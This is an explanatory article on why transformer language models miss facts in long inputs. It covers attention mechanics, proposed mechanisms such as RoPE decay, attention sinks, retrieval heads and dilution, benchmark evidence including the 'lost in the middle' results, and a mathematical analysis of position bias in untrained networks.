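# Why transformers miss facts in long inputs: positional and attention mechanisms, and the evidence for each

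## How attention retrieves a fact, and what counts as causal evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text input, which may be hundreds of thousands of words long, and continues it one short piece at a time. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer, and many can miss a fact that is stated plainly in the input. How often they miss it depends on where the fact is, how long the input is and what else it contains. In the best-known form of this weakness, called *lost in the middle*, models are more accurate on facts near the start or end of an input than on facts in its middle, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

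Researchers have proposed four mechanisms inside the model that could explain why transformers miss facts in long inputs: attention sinks, a decay built into the position encoding, failures in a small set of retrieval heads, and the dilution of attention over many tokens. Newer accounts add the architecture itself and the demands of training. All of them concern attention, the operation a transformer uses to move information from one place in a text to another.

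### How a head gathers information

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Only the attention heads let one token's vector affect another's, so a fact on page two can influence an answer on page ninety only if a head, or a series of heads in successive layers, moves the information there.

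Each head derives three shorter vectors from every token. The query represents the information that would be useful at that token's position, the key represents what the token offers for matching, and the value holds the content that the head passes on. For the token at position $i$, the head compares the query with the key of each token $j$, converts the scores into shares, and adds up the values in those proportions:

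$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is the attention logit, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle expression is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides by the total, so the attention weights $a_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore visible from every position, while the last token is visible only from its own.

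Suppose the input has four tokens, "code", "is", "4821" and "?", and a head at the last token computes the logits 2, 0, 3 and 1 for them. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number that measures how strongly it pushes the model towards answering "4821".

| Token | Logit $s$ | $e^s$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
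| 4821 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.64 | 5 | 3.22 |
| ? | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 31.2 | 1.00 | | 3.34 |

With softmax, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's receives about 2.7 times the weight. The token "code" receives nearly a quarter of the weight but adds nothing to the output, because its value is zero. At the position of "is", the mask would leave only the first two rows, so "4821" could not be retrieved.

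Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward network to a token's existing vector (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023, *The Hydra Effect*). The residual connection carries the existing vector past the layer unchanged. The last token's own content therefore reaches the top of the stack directly, whereas content from any other token has to pass through at least one attention head.

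### Four suspected causes

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula above depends on word order. Many models add position information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives why these rotations affect the match between a query and a key only through the distance between them. If a pair turns by 10 degrees per position, a query at position 12 has turned by 120 degrees and a key at position 9 by 90. Their match depends on the 30-degree difference, so it would be the same at positions 1,012 and 1,009. Different pairs turn at different speeds, and their combined effect tends to lower the logit as the distance grows. In the RoPE explanation,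 this decay is why models miss facts.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large attention weight from many heads regardless of the token's meaning. Softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus weight goes to the sink.

A retrieval head is an attention head that finds the requested tokens in the input and copies them towards the output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and reported that fewer than 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads. If so few heads retrieve facts, a model may miss a fact simply because these heads did not attend to it.

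Attention dilution follows from the softmax denominator. Each extra token adds a positive term to it, so the needed token's weight falls even if its own logit stays the same. The weight falls more when the added tokens have higher logits, and text that resembles the needed fact takes a larger share than text that does not.

### Position effects and length effects

The standard way to measure these failures is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one short fact, the needle, in long unrelated text and asks the model for it at the end. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses the needle "The secret passphrase is CODE.", with CODE replaced by five random characters that the model cannot know from training, and takes its haystack from old public-domain books. The test covers inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and places the needle at five depths, from a tenth to nine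 tenths of the way through. Other versions require the model to use the needle's meaning, because copying the clue does not give the answer. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), for example, the relevant clue may be "Eiffel Tower" and the correct answer "Yuki".

Such a grid of lengths and depths can show two effects that are easy to confuse. A position effect is a change in accuracy when only the needle's place moves, and a length effect is a change in accuracy when only the amount of surrounding text grows. A tester can accidentally alter both, because lengthening the input while keeping the needle at the same relative depth also moves it farther from the question. For example, a needle halfway through 1,024 tokens is about 512 tokens from the question, while one halfway through 8,192 tokens is about 4,096 tokens away.

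Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, removed that confusion by keeping the evidence directly before the question and adding only blank space in front of it. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama-3-8B and 17% for Mistral-7B, two small open models. The tasks were mathematics, question answering and programming, which require more than finding a fact, so the drop may not occur in a plain needle test. The result does show that a longer input can reduce accuracy even when the evidence is in one of the most favourable positions. Fixing the accuracy dip for evidence in the middle of the input might therefore not prevent this loss.

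The curve also differs between models. *MMLongCite* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text. Google's Gemini-3-Pro was nearly perfect at all depths and lengths, but the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance collapsed between 40% and 80% of the way through the input when it had to identify where its evidence was.

Each explanation, taken alone, implies a different shape:

- **Distance penalty.** A penalty of the kind attributed to RoPE favours the end of the input, where the question usually stands, and gives no reason for the start to beat the middle.
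- **Attention sink.** A sink concerns the start and is silent about the end. Even its link to the start is loose, because the sink is one token, while a needle in the first tenth of a long input may sit hundreds of tokens after it. In the recall experiments of *Lost in the Middle* (2025), disrupting attention to the first token lowered recall across the whole sequence.
- **Dilution.** A term in the softmax denominator counts the same wherever its token stands, so dilution alone gives a flat line that sinks as the text grows. There is no U in it.
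- **Retrieval heads.** Their failure implies no particular curve until someone says why they should fail at one depth more than another.

Chowdhury (2026) notes in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the literature mostly attributes the advantage of the start to attention sinks and the preference for recent text to RoPE's decay. Other combinations of causes can produce a similar U-shaped curve. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives profiles that are often U-shaped from the causal mask, the residual connection and the positional encoding, which favor different positions. A U-shaped result therefore does not show which combination produced it.

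### Correlations and proofs

A correlation between something inside the model and its errors is the weakest support for an explanation. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured how much attention weight remained on the needed statement in 126,473 retrieval trials with five small open models. That weight accounted for 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, a measure of how much less probable the right answer became. Input length accounted for 2 to 8%. The attention weight is a strong predictor, but Liu did not intervene on the attention and calls the evidence "predictive, not causal". An earlier layer may have blurred two similar statements together, reducing both the weight and the accuracy.

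In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: observing an association, changing something and watching the effect, and establishing what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

Attention weights need more caution than most measurements because a head's output also depends on the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, an early transformer from Google, in which separator tokens receive very large weights. The separators' value vectors were short, which largely offset the large weights, so the heads collected little from these tokens. A small weight can also make a large contribution. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse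 Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value vector of length 1.

The direction of a head's output vector matters as much as its length. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower". One gives it a weight of 0.30, but its output has no bearing on the answer "Yuki". The other gives it a weight of only 0.08 but pushes the model firmly towards "Yuki". Because an attention map shows only the weights, it would wrongly single out the first head.

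Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the highest weight often mattered more than a lower one, but in many cases had no large effect. A similar problem occurs with single neurons. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), ranking neurons by correlation and ranking them by intervention picked the same neuron in only one of five models.

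A proof about a simplified model removes this kind of doubt, but the model is less realistic. Chowdhury analysed an untrained network in which every head spreads its weight evenly over all visible tokens, and left out the feed-forward parts. With a single layer and no residual connection, every input position has the same influence on the last token. Adding layers shifts influence towards the start of the input, and adding the residual connection creates a spike at the end. Nothing else in that network could cause these effects. But the proof concerns influence, which Chowdhury does not equate with retrieval accuracy, and training may override the architecture's initial biases.

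### Breaking a model and repairing it

Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what stops working. A drop in accuracy is weak evidence on its own, since deleting any fifty heads might cause one. Researchers therefore delete the same number of random heads for comparison, as Wu and colleagues did in their work on retrieval heads. A stricter control takes the random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested, because some layers may matter more than others. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used this control when it disabled 58 heads of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) also used it, and chose the heads on one set of inputs and tested them on another. Gema and colleagues checked for general damage and found that models with their retrieval heads disabled could still do arithmetic and recall facts learned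 in training.

The effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zero is not a neutral value, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the head's average output a slightly more principled replacement. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that zeroing a helpful head could even raise the correct word's score, because of a later normalisation step.

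Ablation can also miss a component that matters. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later attention layer partly compensated by contributing more. They named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda also found it for single heads in several model families, though the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing only one won't reveal that it contributes. This may partly explain a finding that Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that most of BERT's 144 heads could be removed one at a time with little effect.

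Activation patching is more precise than ablation because it swaps information instead of destroying it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and records its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one component's activations with the recorded ones. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The prompts have the same grammar and topic, so neither can explain the change.

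Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, used the technique on Llama-70B, a large open model from Meta. They recorded a head's query while the model searched one list for a fruit, then inserted it while the model searched another list for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit. Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, partly because backup mechanisms counteracted it. When they patched a whole set of heads, the model chose the item that matched the transplanted request in 86% of cases.

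Putting corrupted activations into a good run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting good activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines necessity and sufficiency separately, and neither implies the other. Results can also depend on how researchers measure success and corrupt the prompt, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

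Even a flawless test of necessity doesn't show why an intact model fails. If a model can no longer find needles once its retrieval heads are removed, it needed those heads to find them. But when the intact model misses a needle in the middle of a text, the heads may have worked and a later layer may have lost the result. *MMLongCite* reports something similar, attributing many errors to models failing to use evidence that received high attention.

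The most direct evidence about why a model fails comes from a rescue, an intervention that makes a failing model succeed. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted one in models that process sound. They played a background noise, such as rain, in the first turn of a conversation and asked about it later. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 70% when the question came at once to 56% in a conversation of sixteen turns. In the sixteen-turn conversations, most layers gave the turn with the noise more attention than the other user turns, which counts against lack of attention as the cause. The information had not vanished either, since in trials with a wrong answer a simple classifier could still identify the correct sound from the model's internal state 48% of the time, against 10% by chance. As a proof of concept, they then altered both the internal representations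 and the attention modules while the model ran, and they suggest better representations as a promising way to improve its memory. A rescue like this needs a control, such as inserting the internal state from a recording of a different sound. If that helped just as much, the improvement might come from any disturbance at that point.

When an intervention restores accuracy, the fewer things it changed, the stronger the evidence for a particular cause. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B first recite the relevant evidence from a long input and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of added text, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. But the new prompt was shorter, put the evidence close to the question and left out the competing essays, so either RoPE decay or dilution could explain the result. To tell them apart, an experimenter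 has to change either the positional signal or the competing text while holding the other fixed.

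## The multi-document test that found the loss in the middle

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. The paper on the 2025 recall experiments mentioned above has the same title. The models Liu's team tested are long out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still use the test design because it changes the answer's position while keeping the rest of the input the same.

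### Twenty documents and one answer

Each input was a list of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, followed by a question that someone had typed into Google. Exactly one passage contained the answer. For the other slots, Nelson Liu and colleagues used a search program to find the most relevant passages that did not answer the question. They then moved the answer passage from slot to slot and counted a response as correct if it included any accepted answer. The test used 2,655 questions, and 20 passages came to about 3,000 tokens.

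The models were also tested with no documents, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training, and with only the passage that contained the answer. These two scores serve as baselines for the curve. The table gives accuracy in percent for lists of twenty documents.

| Model | No documents | 1st slot | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
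| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo fell 22 points when the document containing the answer moved from first to tenth in the list. With that document in tenth or fifteenth place, the model did worse than with no documents at all, so it must have answered some questions correctly from memory but incorrectly when given the documents.

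The other curves are less regular. LongChat-13B scored high with the answer passage in the first slot but barely recovered at the end, while MPT-30B did best with it in the last slot. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B, the slot mattered much less than whether other passages were present. Claude-1.3 scored 76.1% with the answer passage alone and 60.1%, 16 points lower, with that passage in its best slot among twenty. Moving it to the worst slot lowered the score by only another 4 points.

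Several checks ruled out simple explanations. The competing passages were in order of relevance, so a model might have learned to trust the top of the list, but the U-shaped accuracy curve remained when the experimenters shuffled them and said so in the prompt. It also remained when the competing passages were random, although accuracy rose. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not cause the curve either, since MPT-30B had it before that training. Tuning shrank the gap between the model's best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 did better only when the answer was near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions did better at both the beginning and the end.

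The team also tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input through an encoder, a stack of layers without a causal mask. On inputs within the 2,048-token length used in training, accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst slots. On longer inputs, accuracy dropped in the middle, producing a U. A U can therefore appear without a causal mask over the input, at least when the input is longer than those the model trained on.

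A second task used a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of meaningless random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but with 300 pairs the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position. Placing the request before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%. The causal mask prevents tokens in the list from attending to a request that comes after them, whereas an early copy lets the model pick out the right pair as it processes the list. The same change barely altered the curve for the Wikipedia questions, so the two tasks may fail for different reasons.

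### The shape changes as the window fills

Later tests did not always find the U, particularly with inputs of around 100,000 tokens. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that the shape depends on how much of the context window, the largest input a model accepts, is full. They define relative input length as

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

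where $L_{\text{max}}$ is the size of the window. An input of 32,000 tokens fills a 32,000-token window completely but only a quarter of a 128,000-token one.

They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, at seven input lengths, from 6% of the window to all of it. They put the relevant text at the start, middle or end of the input and filled the rest with irrelevant text. The start advantage is the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy in the middle, and the end advantage is the accuracy at the end minus the same figure. If both are positive, their sum measures the loss in the middle; otherwise the measure is zero. For example, if accuracy is 80% at the start, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end, the loss is 10 + 15 = 25 percentage points. If accuracy at the start then falls to 65%, the measured loss is zero, even though the model has become worse.

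The experiments showed a similar pattern. The loss in the middle was strongest when the input took up no more than half of the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on text at the end, then on text in the middle, and worst on text at the start.

Other tests partly support this. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-context tests, tested six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best on the most recent text, and in long inputs often did better in the middle than at the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) used program code as the relevant text. With 128,000 tokens of COBOL, an old business programming language, Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy fell to 40% when the relevant code came first. The model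 held up well on Java at the same length, so filling the context window does not always lower accuracy on text at the start.

The 2023 results fit this pattern less well. Twenty passages filled nearly three quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window but less than a fifth of the window of its 16,000-token version. The two versions' scores never differed by more than 0.3 points at any tested position, and both scored high when the answer came at the start. The smaller window may simply have been a limit that OpenAI set on a model able to handle more. In that case, the lengths of the texts a model is trained on may matter more than its advertised window. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U may be prominent in short inputs because models are trained more heavily on short texts.

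Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects reasoning separately from retrieval. They paired each reasoning question with one that required only retrieval. Given "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie", the reasoning question was whether Samantha is younger than Julian, and the retrieval question was whether Julie is younger than Julian. Qwen-2.5-32B got 82% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the paired retrieval question correctly, and 38% when it had not. After successful retrieval, the position of the text made little difference to reasoning accuracy for some models, such as Mistral-Small-24B, but after failed retrieval, accuracy dropped markedly when the text was in the middle. They conclude that the position effects in reasoning come largely from retrieval.

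This evidence is a correlation, and the design may exaggerate it. In most of the published examples, both questions in a pair have the same answer, so a model that tends to say yes when unsure would get both right or both wrong. Pure guessing after failed retrieval would have produced about 50%. Qwen's 38% is lower, which suggests the two answers shared some source of error besides missing information.

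### Where current models still lose facts

On the original kind of test, the curve is now almost flat for large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the twenty-document design with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Two points are about ten questions out of 500, so part of the gap may be noise. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. Most models still had a slight U-shaped curve, which was flatter when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering. The test was also easier than the original, because the competing documents were random.

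The effect is easier to find in small models. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 6.8 points in the English test. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), the older Vicuna-7B's score fell from 62.8% to 51.3% when the answer moved from the first to the fifteenth of twenty slots.

Needle tests with much longer inputs show large differences between models. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no loss in the middle for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, even with the context window nearly full. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels at ten depths and ten lengths, up to each model's limit. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the midpoint. Claude-4.5-haiku had a clear U-shaped accuracy curve, and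 its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. These curves average over all lengths, so they can't be used to tell whether the shape changed near the limit.

Some of the misses were refusals. With a full context window, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 89% of questions about stated facts. The figure fell to 72% when the prompt also told the model to admit not knowing any answer that was absent from the text. The novels and the inserted facts were unchanged, so the facts' positions and the input's length cannot explain the extra failures.

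Questions that need two facts are harder than those that need one. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% and GPT-5 94% on single-fact questions about inputs of a million characters, but 93% and 81% on questions that needed two facts. These scores compare input lengths, not the positions of facts within the input, so they don't measure whether models miss facts in the middle.

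The largest recent losses occur when a whole task is placed in the middle of the input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of text, with 50 problems per condition. When the surrounding text was worked solutions to other problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. The newer MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. The scores of three other new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, differed by at most 4 percentage points between the two positions.

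But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four new releases lost 16 to 56 points when the problem was in the middle. In inputs of 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model back to within 4 points of its normal score for that position, so the models could solve the problems. Competition from similar text probably accounts for part of the loss. The experiment had no condition with the problem at the start, so it can show that accuracy drops in the middle but not that it follows a U-shaped curve.

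On some tasks, models can do best in the middle of a long input. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy on questions about details was lowest in the middle, but most models did best there when choosing a missing sentence. In natural documents, content changes along with position. The team's explanation for the second result is that sentences near the start and end of a report resemble one another, whereas those in the middle contain concrete facts that are easier to match to their surroundings.

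Developers seldom publish scores by position for their newest flagship models. The benchmark table on Meta's *Muse Spark* page compares version 1.3 with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, but it divides the long-context test only by length, into 256K–512K and 512K–1M tokens. Zhang and colleagues found no needle-in-a-haystack scores in the main results tables of the four new releases they tested.

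### What a mechanism must explain

High accuracy at the end of the input is the most consistent part of the curve. Llama-2-7B showed it without high accuracy at the start, and in the experiments of Veseli and colleagues it persisted when the input filled the context window. If a distance penalty causes it, the penalty need not come from RoPE. MPT-30B also did best when the answer was in the last position, and it uses a different position method, ALiBi, which lowers each attention logit in proportion to distance.

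The high start is harder to explain. MPT-30B did about two points better in the first slot than in the fifth, even though ALiBi penalises the first slot most. The causal mask favours early tokens, but a start advantage also occurs in models without one. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) studied two encoder models that turn a whole document into one vector for search. When they joined several Wikipedia articles into one document, the vector resembled the first article most, whichever article that was, and there was usually no comparable rise in similarity at the end. They measured similarity between vectors, not the accuracy of answers, so the cause may differ from the one in chat models.

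A mechanism also has to explain why the advantage at the start of the input fades as the context window fills, while the advantage at the end remains. A preference for the first tokens could explain the fading only if it weakened with distance, was outweighed by the growing number of other tokens, or depended on input lengths that were common in training.

The gap between the best and worst positions ranges from 22 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 2 in GPT-5.2. If the transformer design creates a tendency towards the U, size, training or reasoning before the answer can largely overcome it. The design alone cannot explain why Claude-4.5-haiku had a U on Balzac's novels and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not.

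## Position bias in untrained networks

A language model's weights are random before training, so an untrained network cannot have learned where useful facts tend to be. If it already responds more to the two ends of its input than to the middle, its design must be the cause. Chowdhury argues that untrained networks do have this U-shaped bias, and that the causal mask and the residual connection produce it before training or positional encoding has any effect.

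The argument is about how much each input token influences the output at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. A token's influence is how much that output changes when the token's vector changes slightly.

### More routes from the start

Suppose a network has two causal attention layers, no residual connections and an input of four tokens. Information from token 1 can reach token 4 by four routes, because after the first layer it can be at token 1, 2, 3 or 4. Token 2 has three routes to token 4, token 3 has two and token 4 has one. With ten layers, the counts are 220, 55, 10 and 1.

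In their 2025 work on position bias, Wu and colleagues proved where this leads as the number of layers grows. They analysed attention layers alone, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s vector that comes from input token $j$ after $t+1$ layers. If the query, key and value matrices stay within certain bounds, no logit can become extreme, and softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least some small number $\varepsilon$. Then

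$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i,$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. As layers are added, every token's vector comes to depend on the first input token alone. The limit on each other token's share shrinks exponentially, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t = 30$, the factor in brackets, raised to the power $t$, is 0.74 for the second token and 0.04 for the eleventh.

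If we trace part of the final vector back through the layers, the trace either stays at the same token or moves to an earlier one at each layer, because the mask rules out later ones. Once it reaches the first token, it can only stay there. The meaning of the text can slow this drift toward the first token but cannot reverse it.

The theorem explains an advantage at the start of the input but rules out one at the end. It also implies that deep models collapse onto their first token, which trained models do not do. Wu and colleagues named this mismatch as an open problem.

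A distance penalty does not solve it. The one in ALiBi makes the weight in a single layer fall as $e^{-mx}$, where $x$ is the distance and $m$ sets the strength of the penalty. But the number of routes grows with distance. Wu and colleagues showed that the combined influence is proportional, within constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx},$$

which is largest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. For 24 layers and $m = 0.1$, that is roughly 220 tokens before the end. Influence falls off on both sides of this point, so the curve has one hump, and changing the penalty or the depth only moves it. They found the same competition for RoPE, whose decay is much weaker.

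They also trained small attention-only networks to find one of eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A U-shaped bias, favouring both ends, appeared only when the training data put the answer first or last and the network had a positional encoding. Networks with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favour the start but not the end, even though the training data had answers at both. In these experiments, then, the mask explained at most the bias towards the start, and the bias towards the end depended on the training data.

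### What the residual connection adds

Chowdhury puts back the residual connection that the theorem leaves out. In an untrained network the queries and keys are random, so their logits are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see. Token $i$ sees $i$ tokens and gives each a weight of $1/i$. For four tokens, the attention matrix $M$ and the matrix $N$ for a layer with a residual connection are

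$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M.$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves every token's vector unchanged. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a layer's output that comes through attention; the rest comes through the residual connection.

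Multiplying the layers' matrices gives their combined effect, and the last row of the product gives each input token's influence on the last token. With two layers and no residual connection, the last row of $M^2$ is the average of the four rows of $M$. Its first entry is $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14)/4 = 25/48$, and the others are $13/48$, $7/48$ and $3/48$, so the first token has the most influence, as the theorem implies.

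With $\alpha = 0.5$, two layers give

$$N^2 = 0.25\,I + 0.5\,M + 0.25\,M^2.$$

A quarter of the signal skips attention in both layers, half passes through attention once, and a quarter passes through it twice. The quarter that skips attention in both layers stays at its own token, so in the last row all of it counts towards the last token. That row becomes 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, which is U-shaped.

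The same calculation for other depths and values of $\alpha$ shows how much the result depends on them:

| Layers | $\alpha$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no residual) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 (no residual) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 (no residual) | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
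| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the U disappears after ten layers because the part that skips every layer has shrunk to about a thousandth. The U is still present after ten layers if $\alpha = 0.1$. The residual connection preserves an advantage at the end of the input only if attention's total contribution across all layers is small enough.

For long inputs, Chowdhury replaces the token number with a relative position $x$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After $H$ layers of attention without residual connections, the influence density is

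$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}.$$

One layer gives a flat line at 1. Two layers give $\ln(1/x)$, which is 4.6 at a hundredth of the way through the input, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at nine tenths. Four layers give 16, 0.06 and 0.0002 at the same points. The logarithm makes the curve rise without limit towards the start, and the factorial in the denominator lowers it elsewhere.

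Residual connections turn the formula into a sum over the number of layers $r$ in which a signal passed through attention:

$$\rho(x) = w_0\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_r\,\rho_r(x), \qquad w_r = \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}.$$

The first term is a spike at the last token. It represents the signal that skipped attention in every layer, and its weight is $w_0 = (1-\alpha)^H$. In the sum, $w_r$ is the share of the signal that passed through attention in exactly $r$ layers, and its binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those layers. The profile $\rho_r(x)$ is the previous formula with $r$ layers instead of $H$.

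Chowdhury describes the middle as a "factorial dead zone" with influence of order $1/(H-1)!$. This is about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ for $H = 24$ layers, but it counts only signals that pass through attention in every layer. Signals that pass through attention in just one layer contribute $H\alpha(1-\alpha)^{H-1}$ at every position. With 24 layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, these signals alone give the middle 21% of the influence it would have if influence were spread evenly. Chowdhury acknowledges that such mixed routes increase the middle's influence. The middle can still have much less influence than the ends, but the factorial greatly overstates the difference.

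### The curve before and after training

To test the formula, Chowdhury gave random weights to Qwen2-0.5B, a small open 24-layer model from Alibaba, and measured influence at each of 2,048 positions. The network kept the feed-forward layers and normalisation steps that the formula omits. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Untrained 12-layer and 24-layer versions of GPT-2, which encodes position differently from Qwen2, also had U-shaped influence curves.

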